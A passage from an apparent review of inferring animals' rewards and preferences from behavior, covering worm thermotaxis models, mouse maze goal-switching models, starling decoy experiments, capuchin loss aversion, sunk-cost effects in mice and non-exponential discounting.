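The researchers tested the model's predictions thoroughly. Worms simulated from the estimated values gathered around 20°C. A model with both T and dT predicted the next state of real worms better than a model with T alone (p = 0.0002). When the researchers shuffled the recordings 1,000 times, both kinds of migration were stronger in the real data than chance would explain (p < 0.001). However, they found no relation between the estimated values and how often worms made sharp turns, so the model describes only gentler steering. The method also worked well on artificial worms whose values the researchers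 had chosen, but those worms steered by the formula above, so the trial couldn't show whether the method works on worms that steer differently.

### How an error in P becomes a preference

Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, how a worm moves when it isn't steering. In their model, the worm keeps warming or cooling at its present rate, apart from random disturbances with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. They chose the disturbance size that best predicted the data. They write that the distribution "can be arbitrary selected".

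The choice matters, though. Suppose that a worm at 19°C moves to a slightly warmer spot 60 percent of the time and to a slightly cooler one 40 percent of the time. The formula for the policy gives

v(warmer) − v(cooler) = log(0.6 / 0.4) − log(P(warmer) / P(cooler))

The same track implies different values depending on how the worm would move if it weren't steering. If it would go either way equally often, the last term is zero and the warmer spot is worth 0.41 more than the cooler one. If it would veer toward warmth 60 percent of the time, the two spots are worth the same. If it would veer that way 75 percent of the time, the warmer spot is worth 0.69 less, and the worm has been steering against its body's tendency in order to stay cool.

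The same happens on a whole plate. If the assumed P for a destination is too low by the same factor wherever the worm comes from, the estimated v for that destination is too high by the logarithm of that factor, and the model fits as well as it would with the right P. An error in P can worsen the fit only if it also depends on where the worm comes from.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020) uses this kind of planner for animals that move in groups, and interprets their departures from passive movement as the penalty they are willing to accept for deviating. This interpretation also depends on having the right P.

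### Mice in a labyrinth

Several research groups have estimated rewards from the same recordings of mice. Rosenberg and colleagues gave ten thirsty mice, one at a time, free access for seven hours to a dark maze with 127 nodes (junctions and dead ends). A port at one dead end gave a drop of water and then nothing for 90 seconds. Late in the night, about three-quarters of the runs from the entrance to the port had no wrong turns. Yet the mice spent 84 percent of their time in the maze exploring, and after a drink they went exploring again about nine times out of ten. Mice with water in their cage and none in the maze also explored the maze all night.

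A reward for water alone can't explain this if the mice plan well, so researchers have added other rewards. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow let the reward change smoothly over time. In their method, SWIRL, Ke and colleagues instead assume that a mouse has several hidden goals, each with its own reward function, and switches between them with a probability that depends on where it is. The reward can also depend on where the mouse was one step earlier.

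For each goal, SWIRL uses softmax choice over the values that a perfect planner would compute, with γ = 0.95. Ke and colleagues chose the noise level from four candidates. They "assume the mice acted optimally" because the mice were running the best route to the port within the first hour. They cut the recordings into 238 stretches of 500 moves, fitted the model to 80 percent of them and tested it on the rest. They identified three goals, which they named water, home and explore. A fourth goal improved predictions a little but mostly split exploring in two, so they kept three for simplicity.

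Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, analyzed the same 238 stretches with a small neural network that estimates the mouse's goal at each step from its history. On held-out moves, the logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse did was −0.65 for their method, PRISM, and −0.73 for SWIRL. If these scores are averages per move, they correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.48.

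The planners in the worm and labyrinth studies have a good deal in common.

| Study | Assumed way of choosing | Assumed knowledge | Discount factor γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | best balance of reward against steering cost | how it would move without steering | none |
| Ke and colleagues | softmax choice over perfectly planned values for the current goal | the whole maze | 0.95 |
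| Sheng and colleagues | softmax choice over perfectly planned values for the current goal | the whole maze | 0.97 |

Sheng and colleagues also settled on three goals, although their held-out score kept rising as they added more, from −0.87 with one goal to −0.76 with two, −0.65 with three, −0.59 with four, −0.55 with five and −0.52 with six. They stopped at three mainly because the task has only two obvious events, drinking and going home, which leaves exploration as the third goal, and because the gains shrink from the fourth goal on. They also warn that too many goals break the behavior into pieces that nobody can name. That is a reasonable rule for making a model readable, but it makes the number of goals depend partly on which mouse behaviors people can name. For the labyrinth they also penalized rapid switching between goals, so the long, unbroken stretches of each goal are partly a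 result of that assumption.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes behavior as a mixture of reusable components rather than separate goals, and several components can be active at once. It too assumes softmax choice.

### What the mouse knows

The last two planners in the table start with knowledge of the maze, but the mice did not, and some took up to half an hour to find the water. A thirsty mouse that checks one dead end after another during that time may value only water and be looking for it. If the model assumes that the mouse already knows where the water is, it can explain those visits only by noise or by a reward for being somewhere else, and "explore" may partly be a label for what the mouse had not yet learned. Mice went on exploring long after they knew the way to the water, which suggests that they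 also value exploring for its own sake. But Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the mice may have kept surveying the maze in case something new turned up.

Researchers are still studying what mice know about a maze and when they learn it. Computer models in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) suggest that mice do much of their learning before they find any reward, as they build a model of the maze. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* describes mazes designed to distinguish mice that head in the direction of a goal from mice that use the layout of the paths.

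One of SWIRL's results also mixes knowledge with value. In explore mode, SWIRL assigns a mouse at the water port a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. Ke and colleagues explain this by the 90-second wait before the port gives water again. If so, the mouse leaves because it knows the port is empty, and leaving need not be rewarding in itself. The model's states don't include whether the port is ready, so the mouse's reward function reflects a fact about the equipment, much as the worm's reflects an error in P.

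*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to goals that switch or change gradually with experience. Mice catching crickets switched between a small set of objectives during a trial. As mice learned a labyrinth with cues, their estimated rewards changed. Both models predicted held-out actions and could generate long stretches of behavior that resembled that of real mice in key respects.

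Learning is a hard case for this method because a mouse that learns what a cue means may change its behavior without changing what it values. Suppose a mouse enters the cued arm of a fork half the time at first and 90 percent of the time after training. Under softmax choice with β = 1, the difference in value between the arms has risen from 0 to log 9, or about 2.2. The learning could be entirely in the reward, if following the cue has become rewarding. It could also be entirely in the planner, if water was worth 2.75 all along and the mouse's confidence that the cue marks the water rose from 50 to 90 percent, since (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.75 is also 2.2.

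### Several goals or one thirsty mouse

A mouse that drinks and then goes home may have switched goals, or it may have had one reward function throughout, in which water is worth a lot when the mouse is thirsty and little just after it drinks. Ke and colleagues let switching depend on location for a similar reason, since a mouse far from the port has probably been away for a while and "may become thirsty again".

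The two accounts can fit equally well. Let z be the hidden goal and r_z the reward function that goes with it. Now call z a part of the state, and define a single reward function

R(s, z, a) = r_z(s, a)

If the planner treats z the same way the old planner did, every move has the same probability as before. "Water mode" is then just another name for thirst, and we cannot tell the two descriptions apart from any recording of where the mouse went.

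The two mice could still differ in foresight. In SWIRL and PRISM, a mouse plans for its current goal as if it would have that goal forever. A mouse whose state includes thirst might foresee that it will be thirsty again, which would change its best plan. But a different reward function would then fit the behavior just as well, since softmax choice can produce the observed policy with any discount factor if the rewards are free to vary.

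A helper would judge harm to the mouse very differently under the two accounts. Suppose someone takes away the water port while the mouse is on its way home, 20 moves before its next drink. If the mouse has switched goals and we judge by its current one, it loses nothing, because its home reward function gives no value to water. If only its thirst has changed, and that drink would be worth 1 to it, it loses a discounted value of 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54. The switching account also leaves a helper with three reward functions and no common unit for comparing them.

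Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on a simulated agent that raises the same question. The agent heads for one corner of a grid, and each time it hits a barrier, a hidden counter goes up, making it more likely to give up and head for the opposite corner. They describe this as switching between two goals, but we could also describe it as a single agent that finds its goal less worthwhile the more frustrated it gets.

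### What held-out predictions can test

All of these studies test their models on behavior they did not use for fitting. Such tests can reveal overfitting and rule out planner-reward pairs that produce the wrong policy. Yamaguchi and colleagues used one to show that temperature alone could not account for the behavior of fed worms.

The score, however, depends only on the policy, so two pairs that produce the same π both score

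Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

on any set of held-out moves, where aₜ is what the animal did in state sₜ. The negation of PRISM's mouse, which hates water, would score −0.65 too. Testing on more mice would leave the two tied. Nor would it help to generate artificial behavior and compare it with the real thing, as Jha and colleagues did, because both pairs would generate the same behavior.

Better prediction doesn't guarantee a better estimate of value, even when the pairs make different predictions. In the simulation with the frustrated agent, where the true values were known, PRISM predicted held-out moves best. It also had a clearly smaller error in value for the agent's second goal than a simpler model with only one reward function, 5.60 against 6.74. For the first goal, however, the simpler model had the smaller error, 2.06 against 2.40, though that gap is within the variation between PRISM's runs.

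Ke and colleagues also analyzed mice that wandered around an empty arena. SWIRL predicted held-out behavior there better than two standard models that describe an animal's movements without any rewards. They take this as a sign that learning rewards helps to explain the behavior. It is some evidence that a reward and a planner together describe a mouse compactly. But we could copy SWIRL's final policy into a table, throw away the rewards, and have a reward-free model that predicted exactly as well. SWIRL's success supports the kind of policy that planning for a reward produces, and many different rewards can produce the same policy.

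In the arena study, Ke and colleagues also tried a discount factor of γ = 0.7 instead of 0.95, because earlier work had favored the lower value for these mice. The results were highly similar, which suggests that the estimates are not very sensitive to the discount factor, at least in this dataset. Ke and colleagues did not test a planner with limited foresight or false beliefs. Evidence from outside the animal's choices may help more, such as the correlation of about 0.3 between estimated rewards and dopamine in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

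### Animals that may just follow rules

An indifferent planner would do exactly the same things whatever it valued. Nobody seriously believes that people are like this, though it is logically possible. But it is an ordinary biological hypothesis that a worm follows a fixed rule, and biologists need evidence before they reject it.

Yamaguchi and colleagues themselves describe three such rules in terms from control engineering, none of which involves a reward. A worm could switch direction whenever it was on the wrong side of 20°C, as a simple thermostat does (bang-bang control). It could correct its course in proportion to its distance from 20°C (proportional control), or also take account of how fast the temperature was changing (proportional-derivative control). They conclude that fed worms use something like proportional-derivative control and starved worms something closer to proportional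 control.

Their method would find a reward even in a worm that had none. Imagine a worm that closes a tenth of its distance from 20°C at every step, by reflex, apart from random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.3°C:

T′ = T + 0.1 × (20 − T) + noise

Now take temperature alone as the state, and assume that passive movement has no preferred direction. If we set the variance of the passive disturbances to 0.1, the model reproduces this worm's behavior perfectly, with the value

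v(T) = −0.56 × (T − 20)²

up to a constant. The value peaks at 20°C, and so does the reward, which is about 0.22 lower two degrees away. Choosing the size of the disturbances by how well they predict, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did, would lead us to exactly this setting. Their test with shuffled recordings would not catch the mistake either, since it compares the real worms with worms that move at random, and the reflex worm doesn't. They write that they identified "which states are pleasant and unpleasant" for *C. elegans*. A worm with a built-in thermostat would have given them the same kind of map.

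Mice also follow rules when they explore. Rosenberg and colleagues found that they tend to keep going forward, alternate left and right turns, and take a side branch rather than go straight on. They simulated an agent that used only these tendencies and its last move. It searched the maze about 87 percent as efficiently as real mice, compared with 60 percent for an agent that turned at random, and it accounted for 51 percent of the variation in how often mice without a water reward visited different dead ends. SWIRL and PRISM describe much of the same wandering as the pursuit of a goal.

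Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, mice turned a wheel left or right for a reward, and the better direction reversed from time to time. Their choices depended largely on perseveration, the tendency to repeat earlier choices. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice choose short escape routes to a shelter without first learning what each route is worth. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* models how mice chose between two water ports, using a few internal states and rules for acting and for moving between states. It scores these models on held-out behavior, as the reward-based studies do.

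The case for a fixed rule is weaker for mice than for worms. Direct runs to the water in the labyrinth passed through as many as 11 junctions. When Rosenberg and colleagues rotated the maze 180 degrees, so that any scent trail would lead to the wrong place, three of four mice went to the correct port before visiting the wrong one. The mice could have done this by using some kind of map to reach a goal, but not by following turning habits.

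A good defense of all these reward estimates is that a reward function can usefully summarize behavior even if nothing in the animal represents it. A map of heights predicts where a marble will roll in a bowl, though the marble has no map. Similarly, a single set of estimated values summarizes how fed worms behave on three different plates, and comparing it with the values for worms without AFD cells shows what those cells contribute. Jha and colleagues offer their estimates as a basis for studying how the brain organizes behavior, and a good summary may be enough for that purpose.

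But lifting a marble out of the bowl doesn't harm it. To get from a summary to advice on how to treat an animal, we need some reason to think the animal is better off where the number is higher. Showing that a worm's steering is a reflex wouldn't settle the matter either. The indifferent planner fits every reward function, so such a worm might still value something, but we couldn't infer what from its movements.

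## Hidden needs, simple rules and apparent irrationality

An animal whose choices seem to contradict each other may be making mistakes, or its needs may have changed between choices. A bird that prefers the larger of two meals in the morning and the quicker one in the afternoon may have been hungrier in the morning. If its needs were the same both times, one of those choices would look like a mistake, and an observer could learn something about how the bird chooses from a pattern of such mistakes. Economists and biologists use several tests for such contradictions, but an animal that passes every test may be following a rule that has little to do with what it values.

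### Tests of consistency

Transitivity requires that an animal that prefers *a* to *b*, and *b* to *c*, also prefers *a* to *c*. Otherwise the three options couldn't be ranked. Independence from irrelevant alternatives requires that an animal's preference between two options stay the same when a worse option is added. Animals rarely make the same choice every time, so researchers often use a strict version called the constant-ratio rule, under which the ratio of choices of *a* to choices of *b* must stay the same when *c* is added. Regularity is weaker and requires only that adding an option not make the animal choose an existing one more often.

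*Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* (Rivalan, Winter and Nachev, 2017) gives the example of an animal that chooses a over b 60 percent of the time. When c is also on offer, it chooses a 70 percent of the time, b 20 percent and c 10 percent. This breaks regularity, because adding c made the animal choose a more often. It also breaks the constant-ratio rule, because a's share of the choices between a and b rose from 60 to 78 percent.

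An animal that follows softmax choice with fixed values can never do this. Its choices satisfy

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β[v(a) − v(b)])

and c does not appear in the formula. If an animal breaks the rule, then its values or its choice precision β have changed, or it doesn't follow softmax choice.

Passing the tests shows that some stable ranking of the options fits the animal's choices. It doesn't show that the animal values the options at the top of the ranking, since an animal that always picked what it liked least would pass too. Rivalan and colleagues tested 15 mice in cages with four water dispensers, which differed in either the size of the drop or the chance of getting one. The mice passed the tests, but they responded more strongly to differences in probability than to differences in volume, even when both meant the same average gain in water. They may care about reliability, or they may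 find it hard to tell 19 microliters from 22.

A rule of thumb can be mistaken for a value. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006, *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*) taught capuchin monkeys to buy food with metal discs. Three monkeys divided a budget of 12 discs between apple and another food. The researchers then halved the price of apple and cut the budget to 9 or 10 discs, so that each monkey could still afford roughly what it had bought before. A consistent buyer should not end up with less apple after such a change, and none of the three did. Two of them moved much of their spending to apple. The third, AG, spent 51 percent of its discs on apple before the change and 50 percent after it, as it would have if it were simply splitting its discs evenly between the two foods.

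An economist could say that AG preferred to spend a fixed share of its budget on each food, a standard preference in textbooks. But Chen and colleagues note that AG may have ignored the prices. The two traders swapped sides after every trade, so a monkey that always went to the same side would have split its discs evenly between them. The researchers add that many kinds of random behavior pass this test, as the economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962.

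When an animal fails a consistency test, no single ranking fits all of its choices. This is evidence of a mistake only if the animal's condition and the options stayed the same. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a little later. Her preferences form a cycle, but they aren't irrational, because her condition changed between choices. Rivalan and colleagues report that some theorists would stop treating transitivity and regularity as requirements of rational choice, because an animal can violate them while doing what is best for its survival and reproduction.

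### Starlings and decoys

A decoy is an inferior option that changes the choice between two better ones. Biologists had reported such effects in several animals, but Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that training caused some of them. We can tell a person what each option offers, but a bird has to learn by trying each one many times. A decoy that delivers more food leaves the bird better fed during this training, which could change its later choices.

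Researchers trained European starlings to peck colored keys for food. Each key had its own amount of food and its own delay before the food arrived, and a 60-second pause followed every meal.

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Units per second of delay | Units per minute, with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large option | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick option | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
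| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The amount of food per second of delay strongly predicts what starlings choose, so the large and quick options should have been about equally attractive, and both decoys less so. If birds judge options by comparing them, the slow decoy should make the large option look better, because the large option gives the same amount sooner. The small decoy should do the same for the quick option. But the slow decoy also supplies four times as much food per minute as the small one, so a bird that trains with it is less hungry.

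Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested the effect of hunger by itself by leaving out the decoys. Ten birds chose between the large and quick options and also got free food from a feeder, in the amount that one of the two decoys would have supplied. Each bird experienced both amounts. The birds preferred the large option more strongly when they got less free food (F = 12.1, p < 0.008).

Another six birds trained with the decoys and kept whatever extra food the decoys supplied. They too preferred the large option more strongly in the treatment with the small decoy, where they got less food. The difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (F = 7.4, p = 0.06). However, their preference for the large option also rose faster during a session in that treatment (F = 27.35, p = 0.006), as we would expect if the shortage of food was building up. Comparison between options should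 have shifted preference in the opposite direction, although researchers usually count a shift in either direction as evidence that context matters.

For a final group of six birds, the researchers used the same decoys but gave extra meals, so that each bird ate equally well in both treatments. The effect of the decoys disappeared (F = 0.2, p = 0.677).

The consistency tests led to the same conclusion. When Schuck-Paim and colleagues compared choices across treatments in the birds with unequal intake, they found apparent violations of regularity (p = 0.049) and of the constant-ratio rule (p = 0.039). Those choices alone would have made the birds look irrational by economists' standards. But within a single treatment, where food intake was the same, the decoy's presence at the moment of choice made no detectable difference in either group.

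The experiment worked because the researchers had one hidden variable in mind, hunger, and could control it with a feeder. They produced the shift without decoys by changing hunger, and removed it with decoys present by equalizing hunger. They also had a sign of hunger that didn't depend on the birds' preferences. When only one key was lit, birds took longer to start pecking in the treatment with more food. This difference appeared in both groups whose intake varied, but was not significant in the group whose intake did not vary (p = 0.13).

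The groups were small, and six birds are too few to rule out a modest effect of the decoys themselves. Starlings differ a lot in how much energy they need, so the researchers compared each bird with itself rather than one group with another. The contrast between the groups with decoys therefore depends on one result at p = 0.06 and another that was far from significant. The condition without decoys provides the most convincing evidence because it had more birds and a clearer result.

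Even so, knowing that hunger caused the shift doesn't tell us whether hunger changed the reward function or the planner. Suppose that a hungry bird chooses the large option 80 percent of the time and a well-fed bird 70 percent. Under softmax choice,

log[P(large) / P(quick)] = β[v(large) − v(quick)]

which falls from 1.39 to 0.85. Either the difference in value has shrunk by 39 percent, or β has. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest both possibilities. Extra food may be worth less to a bird with good reserves, so that choosing the worse option costs it less. Or a well-fed bird may pay less attention to its options. The first bird chooses more loosely because less is at stake, while the second would benefit from a clearer signal.

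### Jays and hummingbirds

Schuck-Paim and colleagues reexamined two earlier reports of irrational choices by birds, asking whether hunger could explain them. In one, by Waite, gray jays took raisins from tubes, and reaching further into a tube probably felt more dangerous. Some jays first made 25 choices between one raisin and three at the same depth, while others made 25 choices between two single raisins. All the jays then chose between one raisin at 0.3 meters and three at 0.7 meters, and those used to single raisins were more willing to go deep for three.

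Waite's result fits a bias in which a bird judges three raisins against what it has recently seen. But the jays with the richer choices had already collected about 62 raisins each, while the others had collected about 25. A jay with a smaller store has more to gain from three raisins and may accept more danger to get them.

Bateson, Healy and Hurly found that rufous hummingbirds shifted toward the more profitable of two artificial flowers when a third, poor flower was added. The birds may have been choosier because they were hungrier. If they made a fifth of their visits to the poor flower and divided the rest equally between the other two, their energy intake would have dropped by about 6 percent.

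Neither experiment equalized what the birds had eaten, so neither can separate the bias from the need. Hunger can shift choices in either direction, so a difference in intake is not enough to explain the results. Schuck-Paim and colleagues found that hungrier starlings favored the larger, later meal, but they cite other studies in which hungrier animals became more impatient. An observer who decides which way hunger acts after seeing the data can use it to explain either result.

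### Capuchins and losses

Chen and colleagues then tested whether capuchins share loss aversion, the human tendency to weigh a loss more than an equal gain. Five monkeys could trade each disc with either of two people, who held out dishes of apple. In one experiment, both traders gave one piece half the time and two pieces half the time. The "bonus" trader showed one piece and sometimes added another, while the "penalty" trader showed two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys chose the bonus trader in 71 percent of trades. In another experiment, both traders always gave one piece, but one of them first showed two and removed one. The monkeys chose the other trader 79 percent of the time.

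Let L be how strongly a guaranteed loss repels a monkey and G how strongly a guaranteed gain attracts it. The bonus trader's advantage is ½L + ½G, since the monkey avoids a 50% chance of a loss and gets a 50% chance of a gain. The advantage of the trader who removed nothing is L. The monkeys' preference for that trader was stronger than their preference for the bonus trader (p < 0.023), so Chen and colleagues infer that L > ½L + ½G, which means L > G.

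We can quantify this with a softmax choice model. If the choice precision β is 1, then L = log(0.79/0.21), or 1.32, and ½L + ½G = log(0.71/0.29), or 0.90, so G = 0.47 and losses weigh about 2.8 times as much as gains. Chen and colleagues quote ratios of 2.3 to 2.7 for people. But this assumes the monkeys chose with the same precision in both experiments. If practice had made them 48 percent more precise by the time they met the trader who always removed a piece, L and G would be equal, and the monkeys would have no loss aversion.

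Whatever the ratio, we could read the result as a bias or as a value. The monkeys may misjudge a piece of apple because they had expected two, so that their choices don't track how much apple they get. Or they may dislike having food taken away. Then they are right to avoid the penalty trader, and taking the food away harms them a little each time. Both readings fit the same choices and the same amounts of apple, so we can't use these to decide between them.

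Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) proposed that the monkeys were avoiding delay rather than loss, and the results of their three experiments with monkeys and humans fit that explanation. A trader who removes a piece may hand over the rest later. This easily explains why monkeys avoid the trader who always removes one, but it explains their preference for the bonus trader less easily, because that trader also takes time to add a piece half the time. If the monkeys value apple in proportion to the number of pieces and discount at a constant rate, delay gives the bonus trader the advantage only if removing a piece takes more than twice as long as adding one.

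*Nonhuman gamblers* (Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues, 2014) describes a later experiment in which a safe trader always gave two pieces and a risky trader gave one or three. When both traders first showed three pieces, so that the monkeys could lose but not gain, the monkeys preferred the risky trader. When both first showed one piece, they preferred the safe trader, though less strongly. People often gamble in the same way to avoid losses. *An asymmetry of treatment between lotteries involving gains and losses* reports the same pattern in two rhesus monkeys that won and lost tokens.

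Delay could produce this pattern too. Suppose that every piece a trader adds or removes takes one time step, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. With three pieces on show, the risky trader is worth (3 + 0.9²)/2, or 1.905, and the safe trader 2 × 0.9, or 1.8. With one piece on show, the risky trader is worth (1 + 3 × 0.9²)/2, or 1.715, and the safe trader 1.8. A monkey without loss aversion would therefore prefer the risky trader in the first case and the safe one in the second, and its preference would be slightly weaker in the second case, as it was in the real monkeys. The pattern of choices is therefore not enough to establish loss aversion, although this calculation doesn't show that delay was the cause.

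The comparison with people is also uncertain. Paglieri and colleagues report that adults given exactly the same procedure as the monkeys did not show the pattern, but add that the adults may have been bored or embarrassed.

An experimenter can at least time the delays and equalize them. If Silberberg and colleagues are right, a keeper could make the penalty trader as attractive as the other trader by handing over the apple faster. Any preference that remains once the delays are equal could be a misjudgment or a real dislike of losing food, and no trading experiment has separated the two.

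### Mice that have already waited

A person who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive is letting a sunk cost, one that cannot be recovered, affect a decision about the future. Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* that mice do something similar. Their evidence comes from a task called Restaurant Row, in which a mouse runs around a loop of four feeding sites with different flavors. At each site, the pitch of a tone indicates how long the mouse must wait for food, from 1 to 30 seconds. The mouse can skip the offer or enter a waiting zone, where the countdown starts. It can still leave the zone before the food comes.

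A mouse that accepted a 15-second offer and has waited 5 seconds has 10 seconds left, as does one that accepted a 25-second offer for the same food and has waited 15. Redish and colleagues found that mice were less likely to quit after the longer wait, and so were rats and people in similar tasks.

Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, showed that a simulated mouse that ignores sunk costs can produce the same pattern. It has a hidden willingness to wait, W, measured in seconds. W varies around 18 seconds from one offer to the next, with a standard deviation of 5, and then drifts at random while the mouse waits. The mouse accepts an offer of O seconds if W > O. After t seconds it quits if

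W < O − t

so it considers only the time remaining. Such a mouse accepts about 73 percent of 15-second offers but only 8 percent of 25-second offers, and it accepts the long ones when W happens to be high. With 10 seconds to go, a mouse that accepted 25 seconds has at least 15 seconds of willingness to spare if W hasn't changed, while a mouse that accepted 15 may have only 5. The drift adds to the difference, because the mice still waiting after a long time are those whose willingness held up.

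On this account, mice that have waited longer are less likely to quit because they wanted the food more to begin with. Redish and colleagues concluded that selection at the start was not the cause, because the pattern remained when they made the simulated mouse accept every offer. They attribute the pattern to the model's rule for quitting, which moves further from W with every second. But a simulated mouse that has to accept a bad offer can quit almost immediately, so much of the selection happens a little later. And the rule for quitting moves because the food is getting closer, which is a good reason to stay.

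Their comparison with real animals is a stronger objection. Across 208 mice, the model could match the size of the sunk-cost effect only by mispredicting how the chance of quitting depended on the time remaining. They also found that the effect occurred mainly when the remaining wait was longer than the mouse would usually accept for that flavor, as if the mouse had trouble correcting a bad decision. This counts against the model, which Ott and colleagues had offered only as a demonstration, but it doesn't exclude every model in which a mouse's desire for food varies.

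Schneider, Ballintyn and colleagues (2021), in *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice*, found that sensitivity to sunk costs also depends on the task. Ten mice pressed levers for water, choosing between a fixed number of presses for a small drop and a steadily rising number for a larger one. The sensitivity almost vanished when the larger drop was only twice the size of the small one and the small one required just six presses. Either a bias or a fluctuating willingness to work could produce this pattern.

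Ott and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the two explanations. At a random moment during the wait, the experimenter would replace the remaining time with a new, randomly chosen one. Mice that had waited longer would still tend to have accepted longer offers, but the time they had left would no longer depend on those offers. Ott and colleagues ran the experiment only on simulated mice. The apparent effect disappeared for mice that ignored sunk costs and remained for mice whose willingness to wait rose by one second for every second they waited. The test assumes that a mouse forgets the old offer and judges the new one afresh.

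Even a clear result would leave open what counts as "rational". Suppose that a mouse's willingness to wait drops from 20 seconds to 8 for no particular reason, and the mouse abandons food that is 10 seconds away. Ott and colleagues count this as rational because the mouse acts on its willingness to wait at that moment, which treats the random drift as a change in the reward function. We could equally say that the food was worth as much as ever and the mouse had a lapse, in which case the drift is noise in the planner.

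### How many hidden needs to allow

We can make any animal look rational by assuming that it has hidden moods. Suppose an animal prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Suppose also that it has three moods, one for each pair of options, and that its mood always matches the pair in front of it. It values a above b in the first mood, b above c in the second, and c above a in the third. Every choice is then the best one available, and the animal's regret is zero. The same method works for any behavior if we assume a new mood for every moment of the animal's life. The result is the greedy degenerate pair again, with moods added to the states.

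Explaining choices by a hidden state therefore requires evidence of that state from something other than those choices. Schuck-Paim and colleagues had such evidence because they set the birds' food intake, learned which way it shifted their choices before introducing the decoys, and checked it against how quickly the birds started to peck. Redish and colleagues say they know of no way to measure the simulated mice's drift in willingness directly from behavior. An experimenter could still measure something related, such as how much a mouse has eaten that day, and test whether it predicts when the mouse quits.

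Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that hidden states explain every inconsistency in animal choice. For example, hunger doesn't obviously explain why starlings give up food for information they cannot use. But biases also need independent evidence, because they are hidden variables that we can add until the model fits.

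## Limited foresight and noisy choice

Any model of an animal's choices needs a rule for how value falls with delay and a rule for how often the animal picks the worse option. Most models use exponential discounting, with the same factor γ at every step, and softmax choice, with the same precision β everywhere. Neither rule fits animals especially well. A wrong β makes all the estimated rewards too large or too small, but a wrong discounting rule can change what the animal seems to want.

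### Delay at the fork

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed exponential discounting in 1937 as a simple model of how people weigh the future. He had doubts about it, as Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler (2014) recount in *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, and he wrote that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed". Later economists nevertheless came to treat it as a requirement of rationality. Experiments with people, pigeons and rats then repeatedly found a different pattern, hyperbolic discounting, in which value drops quickly over the first few moments of delay and slowly after that:

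value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

A larger k means more impatience. Suppose the rat at the fork has k = 3. One pellet is a step away on the left, and three pellets are four steps away on the right. The left arm is worth 1/4, or 0.25, and the right arm is worth 3/13, or 0.23, so the rat goes left. If we lengthen both arms by ten steps, the left arm is worth 0.03 and the right arm 0.07, so the rat goes right.

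An exponential discounter would not switch, because ten more steps multiply both values by the same γ¹⁰. A rat that looks three steps ahead would see no food in either arm and have no reason to prefer one. Adding these steps seems to be a good way to tell the three rats apart, but it works less well if their choices are noisy. The table shows how often each would go left under softmax choice with β = 10.

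| Rat | Original fork | Both arms ten steps longer |
|---|---|---|
| exponential discounting, γ = 0.6 | 89% | 50% |
| hyperbolic discounting, k = 3 | 55% | 40% |
| looks three steps ahead, γ = 0.9 | nearly always | 50% |

The exponential rat still slightly prefers the left arm, but both rewards are now so far away that this preference hardly affects its choices, and its behavior looks just like the short-sighted rat's.

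Data from real animals can be just as hard to interpret. *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices* describes three monkeys that chose between a small immediate reward and larger delayed ones. Both formulas fitted most sessions closely, and the exponential one fitted better in 85 percent of cases. The estimated rates imply that a reward lost half its value in about three to six seconds. Yet the monkeys in *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* preferred sequences in which the rewards got larger over time. Discounting alone could explain that only if γ were above 1, but the same monkeys discounted delayed rewards in the usual way in standard tests. A discount rate estimated from one task may therefore be a poor guide to how a monkey values time in general.

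### When the rat changes its mind

Now suppose the arms have their original lengths, but the rat must walk down a ten-step corridor to reach the fork. At the start of the corridor, the hyperbolic rat prefers the right arm, by 0.07 to 0.03. When it reaches the fork, it prefers the left. Every kind of discounting except exponential can produce such reversals, a result that Skalse and Abate (2025) use in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

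Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways of dealing with a preference reversal. A resolute rat would stick to its first plan and go right. A naive rat would plan to go right but go left once it got there. A sophisticated rat would also go left, but would expect this from the start. If a lever at the start of the corridor shut the left arm, the sophisticated rat would press it, while the naive rat would see no need to. In their own example, a naive person buys a gym membership and never exercises, while a sophisticated person doesn't buy one.

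All three rats have the same reward function and the same k, so they differ only in their planners. It is also unclear what would be good for them. Shutting the left arm leaves the rat 0.04 better off by its standards at the start of the corridor, but 0.02 worse off by its standards at the fork. A helper has to decide which standards to use, and can't determine this from the rat's choices because they reflect both preferences.

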